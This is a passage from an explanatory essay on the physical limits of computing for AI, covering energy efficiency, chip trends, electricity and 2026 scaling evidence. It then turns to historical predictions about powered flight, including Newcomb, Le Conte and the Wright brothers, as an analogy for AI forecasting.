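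The Bekenstein bound limits how much information an object can store. Jacob Bekenstein derived it in 1981 by considering what would happen if someone dropped an object into a black hole. If the object held too much information, the total disorder of the universe would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The bound for a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* is 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits. A brain with a mass of 1.5 kg and a radius of 6.7 cm can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

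The bound is extremely high, but it is finite. If it is right, the brain does not have infinitely fine gradations. This answers an objection sometimes made to the argument from principle, that the brain is analogue and no digital machine could capture such gradations. It doesn't answer Penrose, since a system with finitely many states could still change from one to the next in a way that no program could predict.

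No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 cm in a nanosecond. In one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, a signal can travel at most 10 cm, and real wires are slower. In Lloyd's computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times while light crossed the box, so its parts would have to work almost independently. Matching the brain's signal speeds is much easier. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the head. Light in a glass fibre travels 300 km in that time, so a machine the size of a city could have shorter internal delays than a brain.

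### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit is a minimum energy for erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it gives 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced that result, and the output doesn't show which pair it was. A Toffoli gate, which erases nothing, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

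A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. The computer works forward to the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the entire calculation backwards to restore the working space to its original state. A machine that added 3 and 5 this way would finish with 3, 5 and 8 in memory and no intermediate results, after roughly twice as many steps as the forward calculation alone.

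The saving isn't complete. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that blank memory is itself a resource. Blanking it takes the Landauer energy, whether someone else does it beforehand or the machine clears its own memory for reuse. Correcting random errors also takes energy, because it requires erasing the information about which error occurred. Reilly and Lloyd put this at about ε log(1/ε) bits per step for an error rate of ε. With one error in a billion steps, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per step, about thirty million times less than erasing a bit every step.

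In an ordinary chip, a wire charges to signal a 1 and discharges to signal a 0, and the energy turns into heat. A reversible chip instead moves the charge back and forth between the logic and a resonant circuit. The more slowly the charge moves, the less energy is lost. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip for half the power. Running ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would use a tenth of the power, but the total cost of the chips would be much higher. Using many slow chips suits AI, where many processors already work side by side on parts of one calculation (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the distance that data has to travel.

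Vaire's test chip, Ice River, first ran in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it was the first to combine reversible logic with a pendulum-like power supply on the chip itself. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, its energy-recovery factor was 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, where anything above 1 is a net gain. It ran at 500 megahertz and used 22-nanometre technology, which is more than a decade old. The adding circuit is far simpler than an AI accelerator. At the start of 2027, reversible computing has a working demonstration but no product, though AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* promises a path to production chips "this decade".

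### How far present chips are from the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, converts the Landauer limit into arithmetic operations. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and gives one output, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing the Landauer limit of 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule by ten gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. This is about three million times the efficiency of chips in early 2025, which performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a gap of roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

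The factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, has two parts. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules in one logical operation, some 35,000 times the Landauer limit, which accounts for 4.5 orders of magnitude. The other two arise because a chip that performs 10¹³ FLOP per joule uses as much energy on each FLOP as a thousand transistor operations, whereas Forethought allows for only ten erasures per FLOP.

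Ten erasures looks optimistic for ordinary logic. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and about fifty small adders, each of which erases roughly one bit, so a hundred erasures would be a better estimate unless the circuit were partly reversible. Reliability requires a larger correction. The chance that random thermal motion will knock a bit over an energy barrier of height *E* is about e^(−*E*/*kT*). For a barrier of *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half, which is far too high for a usable bit. Getting it down to one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier of 46 *kT*, or 66 times the Landauer limit, and conventional switches waste about as much energy as the barrier each time they operate. With both corrections, the room left for conventional chips to improve is closer to four orders of magnitude than to 6.5.

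Forethought cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the efficiency of chips built with technology similar to today's could improve about 200-fold. The table lists these figures in order.

| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017), peak, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), peak, 16-bit | 2 × 10¹² |
| Forethought's figure for early 2025 | 10¹³ |
| A brain, if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ |
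| Epoch AI's 200-fold gain on 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit at ten erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

If Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain is about right, engineers could match the brain's efficiency without a new kind of chip. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would fall slightly short. Computing at Tim Dettmers's much higher figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 33 W, more than a brain uses, even at Forethought's limit.

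Building human-level AI does not require matching the brain's energy efficiency. A machine that used 1 kW to do the work of one person would cost about ten cents an hour to power. The efficiency gap has more effect on how many such machines the world could run.

### Moving data, shrinking transistors and removing heat

Modern computers use most of their energy on things other than arithmetic. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* gives typical figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 picojoules, fetching data from the small memory next to the processor takes 10, and fetching it from main memory, which is off the chip, takes between 1,300 and 2,600. Even if one fetch from main memory brings back four numbers, fetching each number takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it.

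A language model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each occupies 100 gigabytes. A B200 reads its memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs 12.5 milliseconds to read every parameter once, which it must do for each new token. The arithmetic for that token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. If the chip served one person, its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving hundreds of people at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times after reading it.

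Shrinking transistors also no longer brings the gains it used to. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so each generation of chips could hold more of them without getting hotter. The voltage then stopped falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current when they are off. ARIA, a British government research agency, writes in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that ever cheaper computing is "no longer a given". The agency is backing CN101, a chip by Normal Computing that borrows principles from natural systems.

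Progress continues, but slowly. In June 2026, IBM announced a "sub-1 nanometre" chip technology (such names label generations and no longer measure any part of the transistor). Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that it has nearly twice the density of the technology IBM announced in 2021 and up to 70% better energy efficiency, and that IBM expects it could reach the market within about five years. If efficiency improved by 70% every five years, Epoch AI's 200-fold improvement would take half a century. Better chip designs and simpler number formats have so far made up for much of this slowness.

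All the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, as Zhu and Zhu point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026). A B200 gives off 1 kW of heat from about 16 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as the ring of an electric cooker, which is why data centres have turned to liquid cooling. Stacking layers of transistors, as IBM's new design does, shortens the wires but makes the heat harder to remove, since it still has to escape through the surface.

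### Electricity for AI

Forethought put data centres at 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity in early 2025, with AI taking 10% to 20% of that. AI therefore used 0.1% to 0.3% of all electricity, or roughly 4 to 10 gigawatts on average. That share must have risen since. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year.

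Forethought guesses that AI's share of electricity could perhaps grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. If AI's electricity consumption quadrupled every year, it would grow that much in just over three years. Growth at that pace must slow soon, unless the world builds power stations far faster than it ever has. In the longer run, Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and that collecting all the sun's output in space would add another factor of a billion. These estimates cover only physical limits, and leave out who would pay for the panels and whether people would agree to live among them.

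The price of electricity is unlikely to stop AI companies from getting power. A 1 kW chip that runs all year uses about $900 worth of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars, so doubling the price of power would add little to a company's total costs. Waiting years for a grid connection or a gas turbine is a bigger problem, because the chips lose value in the meantime.

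Electricity limits how many machines people can run at once long before it limits how large a model they can train. At a sustained 10¹² FLOP per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 100 days draws about 12 megawatts, as much as a small town. A one-gigawatt data centre could do more than 80 times as much computation in the same period.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware has hit a wall

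In the December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen", Dettmers argues that people who expect AGI soon treat intelligence as abstract and forget that computation is a physical process. Information has to travel from memory to where the chip processes it, and as transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of moving data. Memory already fills most of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily fit in far more arithmetic units, but they would have no data to process.

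The essay also relies on a rule that steady improvement needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step up in an AI model's ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. The cost stays level as long as chips also become ten times cheaper between steps, but if chips stop improving, the next three steps cost 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as the current one. Dettmers argues that processors stopped getting meaningfully better for their price around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features designers can add only once, such as specialised matrix units, faster memory and number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and concluded, "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

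The record of Nvidia's chips partly supports his view, at least on energy. In 16-bit arithmetic, peak efficiency rose about fivefold between 2017 and 2024, or 26% a year, which is slow by the industry's old standards but still an improvement. Moving the B200 from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises its efficiency by another factor of four, to about 9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, but this gain can't be repeated because there is very little room to go below four bits. On the more generous "sparse" ratings, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips, 4-bit efficiency rises 40% in two years, from about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule for the B200 to about 2.5 × 10¹³ for its 2026 successor, Rubin.

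Dan Fu, a computer scientist who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, answered within days. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it, his reply was that the industry wastes most of the hardware it already has. Leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically perform, and chips that run finished models often achieve less than 10%. Fu also calls models "a lagging indicator", since the ones people were using in late 2025 had trained on older hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 chips of the newest generation had yet to show what they could do. (Together AI sells computing for AI, so it has an interest in the answer.)

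Fu's first argument allows only a limited gain, because use of a chip can't exceed 100%. Training could gain at most a factor of five, which equals about eight months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Some of the waste is also the problem Dettmers described, since chips that run finished models are idle largely while they wait for memory. Better software can reduce this waiting but can't eliminate it. The argument that models lag behind chips allows more time for progress, but only until the models catch up.

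Dettmers's argument doesn't support his title's claim that AGI "will not happen". He defines AGI to include physical work, and much of his case is that the data robots learn from is too expensive to collect. He also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to support herself and a baby with a larger brain. That may be true of pregnancy, but it doesn't limit data centres. If human-level AI means matching human cognitive performance, the physics of computation can't rule it out, because brains already achieve that performance on 20 W. His argument is about cost and timing, so it can be checked.

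Fu and Dettmers disagreed less about what AI was already good for. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling*, Fu said AI agents had become useful even for writing the low-level chip programs he specialises in, and Dettmers advised listeners to use agents or be left behind.

### What happened to scaling in 2026

Dettmers predicted that scaling would last until sometime between December 2026 and December 2027, so the forecast can't be proved completely wrong for another year. Scaling doesn't appear to be ending so far. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before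 its makers train it for particular tasks. The loss keeps falling both in Anthropic's record and in the one OpenAI released a month earlier.

Another part of Anthropic's disclosure fits Dettmers's view better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used in training and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He added that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research.

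backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total covers the later stages of training as well as the first. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov suggests in a reply that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

The plateau that Dettmers thought might be near had not appeared by December 2026, but he was right that gains needn't come from ever larger training runs. In his essay, he had also written that software might outpace scale, which he saw as a risk to companies that had spent heavily on hardware. Anthropic had a stake in both hardware and software. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would cost about $80 million at $3 an hour. Even a dozen such runs would be a small fraction of $40 billion, so the company presumably uses most of its computing to serve customers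 and run experiments. Algorithmic progress may itself depend on having a lot of hardware for experiments.

If $80 million of computing can train a model near the frontier, many companies and most governments could afford the computing, though not necessarily the expertise. McCandlish said that Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶, because the higher threshold would miss some capable models.

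### How much better software could get

Forethought estimated in 2025 that better software could still multiply effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, twice its figure for chips. It started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while growing up, and assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought then added four to ten more, for a total of 9 to 15, arguing that people spend little of their lives in focused study and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method.

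The first part of that sum now looks too large. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-6, but Anthropic's models of similar ability mostly needed less than a thousandth of what Forethought assumed. With a starting figure of 10²⁶, the gap between AI and human learning is two orders of magnitude, and the total becomes 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. Software progress since 2025 may explain part of the difference. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an improvement of six orders of magnitude would take about thirteen years. McCandlish expects the pace to increase as AI does more of the research.

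Software gains depend partly on hardware, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the model at a time makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory with few chips would see almost no benefit and might well discard the design.

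## What experts predicted about powered flight before 1903

The laws of physics allowed aeroplanes long before anyone built one. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, much as brains show that human intelligence is, so writers on AI often mention the people who doubted that flying machines would work. In the decades before the Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, scientists, engineers and journalists argued in print about what bird flight implied about flying machines.

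Most of the argument was about feasibility. In 1869 Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* described flight as "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable", because no available material was as strong, stiff and light as a goose quill.

### Birds as a proof and as a ceiling

In *Flying-Machines* (1885), T. W. Mather reviewed attempts to build a flying machine for Popular Science Monthly. He found the results "far from encouraging", and joked that the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine was likely to know just how to build a flying machine too. But he thought birds completely refuted anyone who called a successful flying machine impossible. He expected that somebody would eventually build one, but gave no date.

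Mather argued that inventors shouldn't copy birds, because nature's designs aren't always efficient. A ship's propeller works better than a fish's tail, he wrote, and nobody would design a steam wagon by imitating a horse. He did, however, use measurements of flying animals. A gnat has 49 square feet of wing for every pound it weighs, a pigeon 1.2, and an Australian crane 0.41, yet the crane makes long journeys. A 600-pound machine with the crane's proportions would need 246 square feet of wing. Mather calculated that it would need at least 18 horsepower to lift straight off the ground, but about 7.5 to hold its place in a 23-mile-an-hour breeze.

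The Wrights' machine of 1903 weighed about 600 pounds without its pilot and had an engine of about 12 horsepower, so Mather's figures were roughly right. He was wrong about the design. He wanted a machine that could rise straight up, and he dismissed the work of William Henson and John Stringfellow, whose machines had fixed wings and propellers and needed a running start. Mather wrote that even if Stringfellow's model had flown, a large machine built that way would have had no practical value. The Wrights' machine had all three features. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, pointed out in *The Langley Aerodrome* that heavy birds also need a run. One bird, startled by a gunshot, had to run 20 yards before it could leave the ground.

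In 1888 Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, used birds to argue for the opposite conclusion. A newspaper reprinted the core of his case as Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, although natural selection has had ages in which to produce one.
2. An animal is a far more effective machine for its weight than anything people can hope to build. So a successful flying machine can't weigh more than 50 pounds either.
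3. A machine with its fuel and its engineer would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.
4. So a machine that lifts, supports and propels itself is physically impossible.

Le Conte added that a bird's brain weighs perhaps an ounce, whereas an engineer weighs 150 pounds.

In the second step, Le Conte wrongly assumes that no machine can outdo nature's best design. Natural selection favours animals that survive and breed, and a bird may gain nothing by weighing 300 pounds. Evolution also has to work with muscle and bone, while engineers can use propellers. Fifty pounds was probably too low a limit even for animals. In 1971 a student in Texas found bones of *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile. Most current estimates put its weight above 400 pounds, which is heavier than Le Conte thought any flying machine could be.

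Le Conte revised his argument in 1894, after Langley had measured the forces on flat plates at the end of a long whirling arm. He now saw two advantages that a machine could have over a bird. A machine can use fixed wings for lift and a propeller for propulsion, while a bird's wings must provide both. An engine can also release power faster than muscle can. Neither advantage depended on new physics, and the English inventor George Cayley had proposed separating lift from propulsion in 1799.

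Wilbur Wright accepted part of Le Conte's second step. In a passage in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he wrote that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to equal nature's machinery. So he concentrated on learning to balance and steer. In Orville's account, printed by American Heritage, the brothers read a book about birds in 1899 and found nothing in a bird's flight that people couldn't build on a larger scale.

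### Newcomb's true law, wrongly applied

The best-known scientific case against flying machines was made by the astronomer Simon Newcomb in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He imagined two machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger one has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Its engine has more than four times the power, but less than eight.

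Newcomb concluded that small flying machines have an advantage over large ones. He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He wrote that carrying a person would take "some new metal or some new force".

The law about areas and volumes is true, but Newcomb was wrong to treat the load that a square foot of wing can carry as fixed. Lift is proportional to wing area multiplied by the square of the speed. The larger machine, with four times the wing area and eight times the weight, therefore has to fly √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Newcomb left speed out when he compared the two machines, although he knew that it mattered. In a later article he explained that a slightly tilted plane ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second.

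Flying faster takes more power. If air resistance grows in step with weight, the larger machine needs 8 × 1.4, or about 11, times the power, but its engine supplies less than eight times as much. So there is a limit to how far a builder can enlarge a given design. Newcomb didn't calculate that limit, which requires measured weights and engine powers. He only asked how many times a machine could be enlarged and still fly, and doubted that any machine could be big enough to carry a person.

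Langley had already gone a long way towards disproving Newcomb's argument by experiment. In May 1896 his unmanned, steam-powered model flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. It weighed about 25 pounds, so Newcomb's prediction about the watchmaker and the insect was five years out of date when he published it. The model's wings spanned about 14 feet and those of the Wrights' machine spanned 40, which is less than two doublings.

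Newcomb also imagined the wing as a solid sheet. He wanted a metal so light and rigid that a piece 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Octave Chanute, a railway engineer, had found a better method by 1896. He set one cloth-covered wing above another and braced them with struts and wires, like the sides of a bridge. The Wrights adapted this structure, and their wings had less than an eighth the area of Newcomb's sheet.

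#### The article of October 1903

Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. He reprinted most of the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). One of the article's arguments was sound: "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." Unlike a bird, a machine has to carry a pilot as dead weight. Birds show that an animal of a certain size can fly, but Mather needed his calculations, or an experiment, to show that a machine could fly with a man aboard.

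Newcomb's objection about landing was much weaker. He argued that a pilot could not stop safely because only speed keeps an aeroplane up. He also thought that any breakdown would be fatal, because a flying machine, unlike a ship, would fall if its engine failed. But Otto Lilienthal had already made about 2,000 glides in Germany without an engine before he died in a crash in 1896. A glider pilot slows down gradually near the ground by raising the nose, which lets the wings support the weight at lower speeds.

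Alexander Graham Bell had answered Newcomb's scaling argument by saying that a builder could in effect combine many small machines instead of enlarging one design. Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to exact copies of different sizes, and allowed that enough hummingbirds could carry a party of people if someone could combine their forces. This was a large concession, because inventors were free to change the design, but newspapers reported the law without it. *The Prospects for Flying*, a digest in a Utah paper, repeated Newcomb's example of a tiny machine that can carry one button, but fewer than four when its maker doubles its dimensions.

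Newcomb wrote that it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. But he left open what new discoveries might bring. In the magazine version quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 book, he called this "not impossible".

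Newcomb's scaling law worked better for airships. Doubling a balloon's dimensions multiplies its weight and lift by eight but its air resistance only by four, so a larger balloon has less resistance relative to its lift. Newcomb suggested a craft at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long. German airships, somewhat slimmer than that, were carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1928. Mather, who was right about aeroplanes, thought that a balloon could never make useful headway, because the wind would burst the silk, but a French airship had flown a five-mile circuit the year before his article came out.

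#### Why past wonders do not prove the next one

Newcomb's 1901 article contains a good reply to the argument that nothing is impossible because so many wonders have come true. Mathematicians had solved far harder problems than squaring the circle with ruler and compass, and then proved that it was impossible. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite, while enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb compared the plan to trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water.

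He also pointed out that someone in 1800 imagining the coming century would probably have included flying machines, but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. The telegraph's success was therefore weak evidence that flight would succeed. He went too far in the later article when he claimed that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors without discovering something entirely new. The Wrights had lighter engines than Cayley could have had, but much of their advance came from patient measurement.

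### Ten million years in The New York Times

On 7 October 1903 Charles Manly, Langley's assistant, tried to fly a full-sized machine from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell into the river. Two days later The New York Times published an unsigned editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It was partly a joke, and the writer suggested that Manly had worn a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. The calculation in it went as follows:

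1. Suppose that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years of evolution to fly well, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand.
2. A bird that needs to fly keeps trying, and its efforts help the process along. The materials of a machine are passive.
3. So mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years".

Even this depended on somebody first improving the relation between the weight and strength of materials.

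The first step used made-up numbers, since birds took millions of years to evolve from animals that couldn't fly. The writer then multiplied both numbers by a thousand without justifying that factor. The writer also ignored that engineers can calculate, test parts separately and copy whatever worked last time. Chalmers starts his evolution argument from the same comparison, but concludes that people who plan ahead should be faster than evolution.

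The Wrights flew 69 days later. The title of EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* is the number of days in the predicted million years minus those 69. Langley's machine had crashed a second time on 8 December, and a week before the Wrights' flight the Times advised him not to waste any more time and money on airships. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints that editorial.

The New York Times was right to doubt Langley's machine. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that it was a fiasco, and that it barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later. The newspaper's mistake was to generalise from one failed machine to all flying machines. Newcomb made a similar mistake about Hiram Maxim's enormous steam-powered aeroplane, which had briefly lifted off its rails in 1894. Because Maxim never followed up the experiment,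 Newcomb inferred that the problem of landing was insurmountable. Maxim more likely stopped because of money, as he had already spent about £20,000.

### Wilbur Wright's pessimism

In the summer of 1901 the Wrights tested a glider at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, and it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur was so discouraged that he told Orville human flight was a long way off, though he flew two years later. Accounts of the prediction differ. Wilbur confessed in 1908 that he had said people wouldn't fly for fifty years. Elsewhere he described the prediction as "not within our lifetime", and Orville remembered a thousand years, which is the figure Time uses. Fifty is the safest version, because Wilbur gave it himself within seven years of the event.

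He too was generalising from a failure, his own. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it. They found that part of the shortfall came from a standard figure for air pressure. Engineers had long taken the pressure on a flat surface, in pounds per square foot, to be about 0.005 times the square of the wind speed in miles per hour. The Wrights' own figure was 0.0033. Mather's table of wind pressures, which he had described as verified "time and again", contains the old figure, so its pressures are about 50% too high. Finding the error helped the Wrights design better wings, which changed their prospects within months.

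In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter dated 1 January 1908, Wilbur Wright stood by an earlier forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. So he wasn't quite right when he said that year that he had avoided all predictions since his mistake. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the Channel. Wilbur could have objected that the French weren't independent, since they had learned from published descriptions of the Wrights' gliders.

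### Forecasts by people who expected success

Many people before 1903 believed that flight was coming, but they were no better than the skeptics at predicting when. The table includes one forecast made after the Wrights had flown, by aviators in France who knew about their claims.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon enthusiasts, 1780s | Balloons with sails and rudders would run regular passenger services | Sails can't steer a balloon, because it drifts with the air |
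| George Cayley, 1809 | Families and their goods would soon travel by air at 20 to 100 miles an hour | Right about the speed, but regular airline services began over a century later |
| William Henson, 1843 | A steam aeroplane would carry passengers as far as India | It was never built at full size |
| Samuel Langley, 1897 | The air would soon be open to travel | Others flew within seven years, but his own full-sized machine failed |
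| H. G. Wells, 1901 | An aeroplane would very probably fly and land safely before 1950 | It took two years |
| Three aviators in France, about 1906 | The French would surpass the Wrights within three months | They still hadn't two years later |

Mather describes the excitement over balloons with some amusement: people expected every gentleman to keep one tied to his gatepost, and moralists worried about aeronauts landing on balconies. The engineering mistake was to think that sails could steer a balloon. A ship can steer with sails because its hull is in the water while the wind pushes on the sails, but a balloon moves along with the wind, so the wind doesn't push on a sail attached to it.

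Cayley was right about a great deal, including the basic layout of an aeroplane, but he predicted that flight would come "soon" 94 years before the Wrights flew. Wells was among the more accurate forecasters in the table, although his date allowed almost fifty years. He also thought aircraft would probably never matter much for transport.

Chanute was more cautious than most enthusiasts. In 1894 he accepted that the scaling law would limit the size of aircraft, but he expected curved wings to do better than the flat ones used in most experiments, and thought the problem of lift was nearly solved. Even after the Wrights had flown, he expected aeroplanes to be useful for sport but not as commercial carriers. Newcomb had been just as doubtful about the business case, arguing that a person with wings would hardly get from Boston to New York faster or more cheaply than by train.

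### Why famous mistakes are a biased sample

Newcomb and the Times appear in collections of bad predictions because aeroplanes were later built. Few people collect correct dismissals, such as scientists' doubts that dynamite could produce rain, or doubts about the wings strapped to a man's arms that an American inventor patented in 1872. This selection effect hides how often experts were right. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed machines and are wrong about five. A book of famous mistakes will contain only those five, and its readers may conclude that experts are always wrong when they dismiss a machine, though they were right 95% of the time. Finding the real rate would require a list of every dismissal made at the time, including those nobody has had reason to repeat.

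The success of powered flight also distorts how we judge the optimists. People remember Cayley as a visionary because his kind of machine eventually flew. If it hadn't, his confidence would look much like Henson's.

People also drop the conditions from predictions when they repeat them. After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had dismissed the flying machine as "a mechanical absurdity". The article then quoted his actual claim, which was only about flying long distances with known materials. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day lasted 59 seconds, so they did not refute that claim until they flew 24 miles in 1905. Many collections of quotations also credit the physicist Lord Kelvin with saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but nobody seems to have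 found the original. He did write in 1896 that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning.

The predictions were also biased by who chose to make them. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* in Chicago in September 1901, he said that engineers had until recently "fought shy" of the subject, which could damage a reputation. Many of the people best able to judge had therefore kept quiet. The most famous sceptics were an astronomer, a geologist and an anonymous journalist, while believers such as Langley and Maxim had already staked money and reputation on success.

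## What the comparison between flight and AI can show

Everyone who wrote about flying machines before 1903 had seen birds fly, yet their forecasts ranged from a few years to ten million years. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that they could have predicted the date well from the power per unit of weight of engines, because powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle on that measure. By analogy, human-level AI may come soon after computers match the brain in computing power.

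### The argument and the graph

Kokotajlo presents a debate between two invented characters: Shorty, who expects advanced AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. Shorty reasons like this:

1. The brain is a giant neural network, so a giant artificial network should be able to do what it does.
2. The variables that matter most are the network's size and how long it trains.
3. Once computers can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should be possible in practice.
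4. Working out the details should then take no more than a few years.

Longs replies that brains learn by a different method and from much less data, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Someone in the 1890s could have said the same about birds. Birds flapped their wings, could also soar for hours without flapping, though few people understood how, and had taken billions of generations to evolve.

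The graph plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines against the date, with a bar for bird muscle. The ratio rises over time and reaches the bar at around the time of the Wrights' flight. Kokotajlo had picked this variable by intuition before an assistant collected the figures, so he could have been wrong about the engines. He already knew the date of the flight, however, so he wasn't forecasting it. The data are limited because many engines have no recorded power or weight, many of the steam figures include the whole locomotive, and the bar comes from a single species of bird.

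He calls flight weak evidence because it is only one case. Suppose that machines with a natural model arrive soon after engineers match that model on the key variable either 80% of the time or 20% of the time. One success from a randomly chosen machine would multiply the odds on the 80% hypothesis by four. Flight wasn't chosen at random, so it should count for less.

### Why a complicated brain may not mean a complicated machine

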